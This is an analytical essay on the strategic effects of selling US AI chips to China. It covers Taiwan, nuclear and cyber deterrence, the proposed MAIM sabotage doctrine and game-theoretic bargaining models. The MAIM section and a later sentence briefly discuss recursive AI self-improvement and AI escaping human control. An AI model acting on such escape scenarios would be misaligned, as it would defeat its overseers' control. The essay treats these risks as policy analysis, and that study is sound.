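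The export controls make military purchases harder. WireScreen describes failed tenders, shell companies, and Chinese-branded servers with American chips inside. The PLA's logistics force also awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent time on chips, and renting requires no shipment that customs officers could stop.

A large civilian sale of chips is more likely to help the PLA through the models trained on them than through the chips themselves. A frontier model takes far more computing power to train than a drone's recognition program, and the PLA adopts commercial models instead of training its own from scratch. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would slow the military too. The H200 licences forbid military use of the chips, but an officer could still download an open model that a licensed company trained on them.

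### From better models to a war over Taiwan

Using an AI model does not necessarily make an invasion more likely to succeed. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that H200 sales will strengthen China's military. It mentions "robotic wolves" in an amphibious landing exercise in October 2025. This shows that the PLA is working on autonomous machines for amphibious landings, but not that more H200s would make those machines fight better.

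Finding ships is a more plausible use of AI. American forces coming to Taiwan's aid would have to avoid Chinese missiles while crossing the Pacific, and a model that sorted satellite and radar data quickly could give those missiles more current target locations. McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA is experimenting with AI to track activity at sea and improve its space capabilities. If these efforts worked, they would weaken deterrence by denial, because Beijing would expect fewer American ships to arrive.

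Taiwan and the United States can use AI too. An invasion fleet has to cross about 130 kilometres of open water at the strait's narrowest point, so AI tools that find ships may help the defender at least as much as the attacker. Progress in AI could therefore favour either side, but a chip sale to China adds capability only on China's side.

Armed forces also take years to buy equipment and train people to use it. A gain of a few months in commercial models would matter little to an invasion if the PLA needed three years to put them into service. But planning and targeting software can spread faster than new drones or missiles, and the gains from repeated sales could accumulate. No public evidence shows that AI has changed Beijing's estimate of its chances in a conflict over Taiwan.

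### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan and elsewhere believe that the island's chip industry protects it. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, separates this "silicon shield" into two claims. The first is that China may hold back because a war would disrupt chip imports on which it largely depends. The second is that the United States is more likely to intervene because it depends on the same factories. In the worked example, China's dependence is the supply worth 10, while American dependence lowers China's chance of success and raises the cost of war.

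Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in AI. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War* argues that chips are unlikely to restrain Beijing, which cares more about keeping unification possible. It expects a Chinese blockade or invasion to cost the world economy trillions of dollars and cause a depression, but argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost.

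That reply is persuasive if there is a declaration of independence, but less so in an ordinary year. A government that would accept any loss to prevent permanent separation may still avoid a war that would bring heavy losses while it thinks waiting helps it. Dependence could therefore help delay a war even if it could not prevent one in an extreme crisis.

American export controls have already reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, so a war would not deprive them of those. H200 sales would restore some dependence, but Beijing has held most of the shipments in Hong Kong. Whatever its motive, a government that turns away foreign chips would lose less if it later broke with the supplier. China still relies on Taiwan for many less advanced chips.

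A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) questions the American half of the claim, noting that Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, while the island has been a chip power for two decades at most. This history shows that the American interest does not depend on chips, but chips could still strengthen it.

The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwanese chips. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwanese companies have committed to investing $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries. As of early 2026, though, only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was operating, so Taiwan will still supply most of these chips for some time.

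Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares the shield to the Confederacy's cotton embargo in the American Civil War, which the Confederacy hoped would make Britain need cotton badly enough to intervene. Britain did not intervene, and the article concludes that economic leverage weakens once it makes the other side adapt. Taiwan has not withheld its chips, so its customers have less reason to adapt quickly, but both Washington and Beijing are already doing so.

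The factories could also attract an attack. The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) warns that China may want them, which would raise the value of success in the worked example. Some Americans have therefore proposed planning to destroy the factories if China invades. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* replies that the United States could keep China from using TSMC without destroying it. Even if China captured the factories intact, it might be unable to run them for long without foreign parts and servicing.

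### Cutting a rival off

Conversely, export controls could make war more likely. Suppose China already has enough chips to put p at 0.50, and Washington then cuts off all further supply. China has no imports left to lose, so the expected result of an attack is +5. If China also expects American forces to pull ahead and reduce p to 0.40 within a few years, the expected result of an attack at that point is −5. China would then expect to gain only by attacking now, even though nothing else about the dispute has changed.

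The usual historical example is Japan, whose leaders went to war in 1941 after an American oil embargo, while their navy still had fuel. A chip embargo puts less time pressure on the target country than an oil embargo, because the chips it already has keep working.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They give three reasons to doubt that one would begin over AI: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They are more worried that an AI race could turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into a war, because Taiwan makes so many advanced chips.

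US chip export controls weaken deterrence over Taiwan in one respect. If a war stopped TSMC's factories, American AI companies would lose most of their new chips, while Chinese companies would lose far less because they are already barred from the best ones. The more completely Washington cuts China off, the more a war would damage the American lead. Beijing would still have to accept all the other damage a war would do to China.

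China has been under tight chip controls since October 2022. It has responded with restrictions on minerals and support for its own chipmakers, but has not attacked Taiwan. Those four years are evidence against the idea that a chip embargo quickly leads to war. They are weaker evidence of what China would do if it expected to fall permanently behind.

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal, the victim would still have 30 warheads, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities.

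Some analysts fear that AI could remove this protection by locating submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could do so. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a state that feared for its deterrent would respond with countermeasures, and could smuggle weapons into enemy cities if its missiles became vulnerable. Only a few weapons would need to get through, so even a rival without advanced AI could still threaten an attacker.

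Fearon's argument is stronger for AI that exists now or is likely to exist soon. An attacker would need to be nearly certain about hundreds of hidden weapons at once and could not test its plan in advance. Neither side can settle what a superintelligence might invent. But as Rendall and colleagues observe, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis. A weaker state might also automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

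America's AI lead threatens China's deterrent more than China's AI threatens America's, which changes the usual argument about chip sales. McGuire wants tighter controls to widen the gap and argues that a smaller gap would let China use AI to hold the United States at risk. If Pimpale is right, a much wider gap could instead make Beijing fear for its ability to retaliate. Selling chips to China might then stabilize the nuclear balance while making Chinese conventional forces or hackers more capable. If Fearon is right, a sale of any likely size would make almost no difference to the nuclear balance.

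### Cyberattack

States spy on one another's networks constantly, and deterrence does little to stop them. It may do more to prevent attacks that would shut down a power grid or a hospital system. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. No state has yet shut down the American grid with a cyberattack, though that may also be because attackers lacked the ability or a reason to try.

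The evidence that AI capability reaches the attackers is better for cyberattacks than for a Taiwan invasion. In January 2024, a unit of China's Cyberspace Force ordered servers with A100-class chips and required that the servers run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to WireScreen. Another cyber unit bought A100s together with American-made security equipment, which WireScreen considers consistent with a range for testing attacks. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that extra computing power can also make an existing model better at hacking.

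AI could also weaken deterrence by helping attackers hide their identity. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of success and would be worth 100 to the attacker if it succeeded, so the expected gain is 40. If the victim identified the attacker, it would retaliate and inflict a loss of 60. With an 80 percent chance of identification, the expected punishment is 48, and the attacker expects a net loss of 8. If the attacker uses AI to imitate another country's hackers and the chance of identification falls to 50 percent, the expected punishment falls to 30 and the attacker expects a net gain of 10, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed.

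Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair software flaws first. A seven-month American lead gives American defenders up to seven months to do this before Chinese models become as capable, provided that Chinese hackers cannot use the American models. A chip sale that shortened the lead by three months would leave them at most four. New hacking software needs no shipyard or production line, so attackers can use a gain in capability within days. A few months of progress are therefore more likely to matter for cyberattacks than for an invasion or a nuclear strike.

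### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Deterring a bid for AI superiority is largely a proposed strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

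Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Each advance could then speed up the next, turning a small lead into an overwhelming one. Rivals could not trust the leader's promise to use that power peacefully, and would also fear that the leader might lose control of it. They would threaten to interfere, first through covert sabotage and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. If each government expected this response, none would attempt the recursion.

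Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on acting before a rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

Chip controls are part of the plan's "nonproliferation" effort, which aims to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, especially to terrorists. They can also help governments locate large numbers of chips, so they can recognise a dangerous project and know where to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose checks on chip locations and inspections of data centres. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis suggests drawing the red line at advanced chipmaking or at the concentration of chips in data centres, because outsiders can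 observe these more easily than a model's abilities.

But controls that keep China far behind also give it more reason to sabotage American projects. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, stresses that the gap between the two countries matters more than when either builds superintelligence. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would have little to fear. He adds that a shortage of chips could leave China uncompetitive even if it stole the best American models. Selling China chips could therefore reduce its motive for sabotage, but Washington would then face a stronger Chinese project.

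### Objections to the sabotage threat

Critics say nobody would know when to strike a rival's AI project. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter, since nobody has tested exactly which attack on the American grid would bring retaliation. They also expect AI's recursive self-improvement to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond.

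The comparison with the grid is weak because a change in how a laboratory does research is not visible to everyone the way a blackout is. No government treated the recent AI-driven acceleration of Anthropic's research as a provocation. Research could become fully automated through more changes of that kind.

Sabotage might also fail. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to bury, and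 that protecting them would take money and time away from research.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would succeed. Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by losing it to an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is still useful if it slows the project or pushes the rival towards safer methods. That may be true, but sabotage would then delay a rival more than deter it. To deter a determined state, the threat would have to include losses beyond the project itself, such as attacks on other industries or military bases, which bring a much greater risk of war.

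MAIM could also become more dangerous as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Mazarr adds that the nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first. He prefers mutual promises of restraint and defences that let each country survive an AI-enabled attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the American AI industry more resilient instead of relying on winning or restricting the AI race.

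Delaney estimates how likely the stand-off is, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a theory can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is plausible.

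How much a chip sale matters to this stand-off depends mainly on how suddenly AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, in which case a Chinese gain of a few months would give neither side a reason to strike. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, the same few months could determine whether China has a comparable project when the American one begins to accelerate.

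## Trading away a source of future power

A chip sale can weaken the seller's bargaining position even if nobody ever attacks. Rival states settle most of their disputes by negotiation, and what each can get depends partly on how well it would do in a war. If imported chips improve the buyer's prospects in a war, the buyer can ask for more the next time the two negotiate over, say, Taiwan or the South China Sea.

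Most traded goods, such as soybeans, don't change the balance of power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies goods that do. Its main case is territory, because a state that gains a province can use the province's resources to build a bigger army and then demand another. In the model, two states divide territory in every period, and the current division determines each state's chance of winning a war in the next period. One state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights.

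Fearon found that the weaker state usually gives way, even though it can foresee the later demands, because the stronger state asks each time for a slice too small to be worth a war. These slices are much smaller than they would be if the good had no military value. Suppose a state values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), its chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the harm it would suffer from a war equals the value of holding the whole territory for a year. It would concede 10 percent of a good with no military value in a single round, but only 1 percent per round of one that adds to power.

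Chips differ from provinces in ways that favour the seller. Nvidia can make another chip, and a chip loses value with age. China also cannot credibly threaten war over an export licence, so if the United States refuses one, normally the only result is that no sale takes place. The seller can therefore consider what it would need in return to make up for the bargaining strength it loses.

### A worked example

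Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 each year. A war would give everything to the winner but leave each state 10 a year worse off. The seller of chips would win with probability 0.6, so it could expect 60 − 10 = 50 a year from fighting, and the buyer 40 − 10 = 30. Peace saves them 20 a year. If they split that saving evenly, the seller gets 60 and the buyer 40.

| | Seller's chance of winning | Seller's result from war | Buyer's result from war | Seller's share in peace | Buyer's share in peace |
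|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| After the sale | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The sale shifts leverage worth 10 a year from the seller to the buyer. The buyer will pay no more for that leverage than the seller needs for giving it up, so a deal also requires some commercial gain. If the chips cost 20 to make and are worth 30 to the buyer's companies, the two states have a commercial gain of 10 to share.

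The price must still cover the lost leverage. If the seller loses 10 a year forever, starting next year, and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 + …, or 90. If the buyer's advantage halves each year, the loss is worth only about 16. In general, the loss is worth *δL* / (1 − *δr*), where *L* is the first-year loss, *δ* is the discount factor and *r* is the fraction of the advantage that survives each year.

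The ten-point shift is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a chip sale would change the odds of a war, and ten points is probably too much for a sale that speeds up Chinese AI by a few months.

### How long the advantage lasts

| Buyer's advantage | Seller's loss in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value of the whole loss today |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears after a year | 10, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Halves each year | 10, 5, 2.5 | 16 |
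| Shrinks by a fifth each year | 10, 8, 6.4 | 32 |
| Lasts for ever | 10, 10, 10 | 90 |
| Grows for three years, then lasts | 10, 20, 30 | 244 |

A single shipment of chips probably belongs near the top of the table, because the chips matter less as the seller installs more and better ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes impressive growth in the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips. If the seller's total computing power doubled every year, the shipment's computing power as a fraction of that total would halve every year, which is roughly the halving case. Selling chipmaking machines is closer to a permanent loss.

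The bottom row describes a sale that helps the buyer's laboratories find better methods sooner, and those methods then help them find still better ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this possibility for the United States, whose small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. The advantage would outlast the chips, which would be obsolete within a few years. A seller that gave this case a 20 percent chance and the halving case an 80 percent chance should value its loss at about 62, with nearly four-fifths of that coming from the less likely case. Counting chips therefore cannot settle much of the disagreement about chip sales, which is about how AI research will develop.

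Fearon's model adds a reason to doubt that a small concession would lead to ever larger ones. If a slightly larger share of resources greatly improves a state's odds in war, each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, and the weaker state ends up with almost nothing. If it improves the odds only a little, concessions stop at a rough balance. Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons put the major powers in this second, more stable situation. That would hold for the United States and China unless AI undermined their ability to retaliate.

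### Why future promises make poor payment

The buyer might promise to keep accepting 40 a year after the sale. But once it has the chips, it can get 50 by reopening the terms, and no court can enforce that promise. An offer to pay the seller 10 a year in minerals has the same weakness. If the buyer stops paying, the seller will have less bargaining power than it had when it made the deal.

This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and have reason, to break its promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when it is serious enough to cause a war. A state whose power is growing can try to buy off its rival, but it can credibly promise only what it would still be willing to pay once it is strong. If that is less than the rival could get by fighting now, the rival fights. The condition for war is

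*δM*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and the declining state could secure by fighting and *B* is the value of everything they divide, all added up over the future. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side what peace saves.

In the example, the buyer is the rising state. The left side is 0.9 × 400 − 300 = 60 and the right side is 1,000 − 800 = 200, so the sale would not lead to war. The buyer's chance of winning would have to jump from 0.4 to about 0.66 in one year before the seller preferred to fight. The seller would refuse to sell at a much smaller increase.

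Fearon concluded that any sudden jump in power, however small, could cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell traced this result to an assumption that made the losses from war negligible over an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of all the benefits, a jump must be at least *d* / (1 − *d*) to cause war. That threshold is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits and 100 points for one that destroys half, in which case no shift in power could make fighting worthwhile. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much, which is a strong reason to expect that a bad chip deal would usually lead to lost leverage, not war.

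The commitment problem also applies to a United States that withholds chips and pulls ahead. Suppose that without a sale, its chance of winning a war would rise from 0.6 now to 0.9 next year. China could secure 300 by fighting now. Washington could credibly offer it only 280, made up of this year's 100 and a later stream worth 180 today, because a stronger United States would not settle for less than it could win. If selling chips limited the American chance of winning next year to 0.8, the credible offer would rise to 370, and China would prefer peace. A rising state can thus make its promise believable by giving up some of the power it would otherwise have to promise not to use.

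Patell and Guest look for ways to reassure a rival without giving up that power, such as public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. They doubt that embarrassment would be enough if AI gave one state overwhelming superiority, because the gains from breaking the promise would be so large. Even a sincere promise may not last, because a government's intentions can change with its personnel.

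### Payment in advance, instalments and repeated dealings

A buyer that pays before delivery cannot default later. The 25 percent that Washington collects on H200 sales avoids this risk because the money arrives with the chips, whereas China's pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods a year depends on later decisions in Beijing. But the buyer may be unable to pay enough at once. In the example, its whole income this year is 40, which covers the loss of 16 from a fading advantage but not the loss of 90 from a lasting one. Advance payment therefore works best for an advantage that fades. For a lasting one, the buyer would have to borrow or hand over something it already owns, such as a stockpile of minerals.

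A buyer can pay a large price more easily in small instalments. If the seller divides the chips into ten shipments, and each permanently lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, the seller's loss from each shipment is worth 9. The buyer can pay that from its yearly income. If it defaults, it gets one shipment free but forfeits the rest.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, reach a similar result for payments that a weaker state makes to avoid an attack. A lump sum fails because the aggressor can take it and attack anyway. A continuous stream can keep the peace, even if it gradually makes the aggressor stronger, because the aggressor would lose future payments by attacking. Medieval cities bought off stronger neighbours this way, with yearly contributions. The arrangement can break down when the parties are risk-averse, because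 the weaker side may fear total defeat so much that it will not accept a steady decline towards it.

Instalments protect the seller if the buyer fails to pay, but they don't stop the seller from agreeing to too many shipments. In Fearon's model, the stronger state also gets what it wants through a series of small demands. A government that judges each licence separately could approve ten shipments that it would have refused as a package.

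The prospect of later dealings can also give the buyer a reason to keep its word. A buyer that could gain 10 a year by reopening the terms has reason not to if it would lose trade worth 12 a year as a result. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason both to keep it and to hold out for better terms before signing. The lost trade must also remain large enough to matter to the buyer, and Patell and Guest observe that sums that look very large today could seem trivial to a state that AI had made much richer. Repeated dealings are therefore a better safeguard for an ordinary truce than for a deal that might help one side gain a decisive lead.

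### When rivals should refuse a profitable trade

International relations scholars have long argued over whether a state should refuse a trade that benefits both sides if the other side gains more. In the late 1980s, the realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that concern about these relative gains limits cooperation because a partner may later become an enemy. A government can reason this way even if it cares only about its own share, as each state does in the worked example. The seller there still has to consider the buyer's gain because the buyer can turn it into leverage. This reasoning is weaker in disputes where nobody would believe a threat of force, such as one over soybean tariffs.

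In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) emphasize trade's effect on military power, which they call a security externality. Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer partner can afford stronger forces. Those forces help a state if the partner is an ally but threaten it if the partner is an adversary, so Gowa and Mansfield expect freer trade within alliances than across them. American chip rules fit this pattern, since they are looser for most allies than for China.

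Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, replied that a state can respond to a richer rival by arming. Suppose a trade brings the seller 6 and the buyer 10. If the buyer spends 2 of its gain on weapons, the seller can match that and still be 4 better off. If the buyer spends 8, the seller has to spend more than it gained to keep up, so it should have refused the trade. On this view, a rival's large gain is a reason to refuse only if the rival spends much of it on its military.

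Alekseev and Lin (2025) offer a rough illustration for chips in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*. Of each dollar of American chip exports to China, about 20 cents' worth reaches the Chinese military and about 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside electronics. They derive an export tax that rises with military use and falls if China can easily substitute its own chips. A ban is second best, for a government that cannot set the right tax. They also find that support for domestic industry does five times as much for the military balance as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic. This finding favours Morrow's advice to trade and arm.

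But Morrow's test measures money, and a chip's military value may exceed its price. If a model trained on civilian chips helped missiles find ships, the United States might have to spend far more than the chips are worth to restore the balance. The test works for chips only if the seller can offset their military effect at a reasonable cost. That seems likely if a sale brings China a few months of progress, but unlikely if getting compute early yields a lasting lead.

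Grinberg finds in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* that states at war keep trading goods with the enemy when they expect the war to end before those goods can add to military capability. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let its firms sell Germany cotton, jute and steel. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington came to expect a longer war and extended its sanctions from goods used in defence production to parts and then, after about 15 months, to raw materials. By this test, selling chips to a rival is safer before a short war that would start soon than during a rivalry that lasts decades. Chips used for hacking are the exception, because new software can be in use within days.

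The public may distinguish less carefully between safe and risky sales. Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the US–China trade war, reported in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, and found that when both countries gained from trade, people wanted their own country to gain more. A president may therefore have trouble defending even a safe sale if China appears to have got the better deal.

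### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two states, and adding a third can change the answer. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains hinder cooperation most when there are only two rivals. With several, a state that refuses a trade may fall behind the others, who go on trading. This risk is smaller for the best AI chips, since a few allied countries control nearly the whole supply. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) added that alliances can shift and that economic conflict can make a threat worse. A sale can also harm a third state. If it improved China's odds in a war over Taiwan, Taiwan would bear much of the loss in bargaining strength, while Washington would receive the payment.

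There is also no single decision-maker who weighs the profit against the loss. Nvidia's shareholders receive the profit on an H200, while the country bears any loss of leverage, so the company would sell more than the country should want. A licence or a tax can correct this only if officials consider the long term. A leader who counted only the next two years would value a permanent loss of 10 a year at about 17 instead of 90. Rivals may also not distinguish between a company and its state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American national power.

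The two sides may also disagree about what the chips are worth. If the buyer expects a permanent advantage and the seller expects it to halve each year, the buyer will pay up to 90 for leverage that the seller values at 16, so they will easily agree on a price. One of them is wrong, and the seller will not know which until after delivery. If the seller is the one who expects a permanent advantage, no sale takes place, even if the chips would have made little difference.

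Finally, the states in the example divide a fixed 100, whereas an AI accident could shrink the total for both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear stand-off with a race to build AI as capable as humans. In the stand-off, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V** = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of acting. With *π* = 0.5 and *I* = 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the required prize from 120 to 1,020, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the AI race, a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival may cause the same disaster. The expected damage then drops out of the decision, and the race continues however bad an accident would be.

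That result assumes that neither side's caution affects the other, but an agreement between them could change that. A chip sale could raise the risk by narrowing the lead and pushing both sides to hurry, or lower it by easing the weaker side's fear of being left behind. A state with an income of 60 would lose about 50 in today's terms from an added 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, three times the loss from a fading shift in power. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments that dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, so negotiators may leave this loss out of the price.

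## Whether export controls work as leverage

A government can keep an export control to leave a rival with fewer chips or to trade it for concessions. The United States imposed the October 2022 controls to limit China's chip supply and has never publicly named a concession that would end them. By contrast, it dropped its 2025 ban on chip-design software after about five weeks as part of a deal over magnets. The two purposes conflict because China will make concessions only if it expects relief from the controls, and granting that relief would let it get more chips.

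The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a guard who threatens to shoot a man if he takes another step is also promising not to shoot if he stops. A man who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling also thought it harder to make a rival act than to deter it from acting, partly because the rival has to know how much compliance is enough.

Suppose a control costs China *C*, and Washington demands something that would cost China *k*. Beijing expects relief with probability *p* if it complies and *r* if it refuses. Complying is worthwhile only if

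(*p* − *r*) × *C* > *k*

The table uses invented numbers and sets *k* at 30.

| What Beijing expects | *C* | *p* | *r* | Gain from complying | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief if it complies | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | Yes |
| No relief whatever it does | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Relief even if it refuses | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | No |
| Relief if it complies, but it has substitutes | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28 | No |

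A permanent control gives no leverage, however much it hurts, because Washington can't offer to lift it. A statute barring sales of the best chips would strengthen the direct effect on China but leave a president with less to offer. Leverage also disappears if Beijing thinks it can get relief without conceding anything. The H200 approval gave it reason to think so, because Washington announced no Chinese concession in return, and Reuters reports that the change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

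Washington can ease the conflict by trading some controls and keeping others, as it did when it offered the H200 and withheld Blackwell. But it has changed which controls it is willing to trade. In June 2025 a senior adviser to Trump ruled out concessions on Nvidia's high-end chips, and in December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Blackwell will follow if China waits.

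American promises of restraint have been hard to rely on too. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had received "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off". *Chips and Soybeans*, a ChinaFile exchange among China specialists later that month, quotes the remark. Two weeks after the talks, the Commerce Department issued its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing responded with much broader rare-earth controls. The rule may not have broken the promise, because Bessent had not said publicly which actions he meant.

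### Denial and dependence

Supporters of denial want to hold China back by selling it as little as possible. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Denial does not require China to change its behaviour, so it needs no threats or promises.

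Supporters of keeping China dependent would sell to it while retaining the power to stop. The economist Albert Hirschman explained this logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours. By the late 1930s Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only a small part of Germany's imports. Halting this trade would have ruined many Bulgarian farmers but barely affected Germany, so Bulgaria had reason to please Germany.

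Hirschman distinguished this "influence effect" from a "supply effect", in which imports directly strengthen the country that buys them. A chip sale has both effects. China gains computing power, and the United States gains influence to the extent that China would suffer if the sales stopped. The harm to China would depend on how much it benefits from the trade and how long it would take to find another supplier.

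The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as the international payments system tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut a rival off. In 2012 the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and Iran lost the service at once.

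Rented computing power fits this model better than chips do, because delivered chips keep working after a cut-off. Nvidia's programming tools also resemble a network, because engineers who have written software for Nvidia chips would need a lot of time and money to switch to Huawei's.

American officials have sometimes defended chip sales in terms close to Hirschman's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones. Huang argued instead, in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to grow. He compared this to the loss of American leadership in 5G, the mobile-phone standard. Two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate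 Banking Committee called for the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology.

Neither of Huang's statements includes a threat to stop selling, and a chip company would lose money by stopping. Market share gives Washington leverage over Beijing only if officials are willing to interrupt the trade and Beijing knows what would make them do it. The published conditions for H200 licences cover buyers, quantities and uses, but not China's conduct towards Taiwan or its exports of rare earths.

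### China's restraint in buying American chips

Dependence also requires a willing buyer. When Washington allowed H20 sales in July 2025, Chinese regulators urged companies to choose domestic chips, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese officials and contributed to the campaign against the chip.

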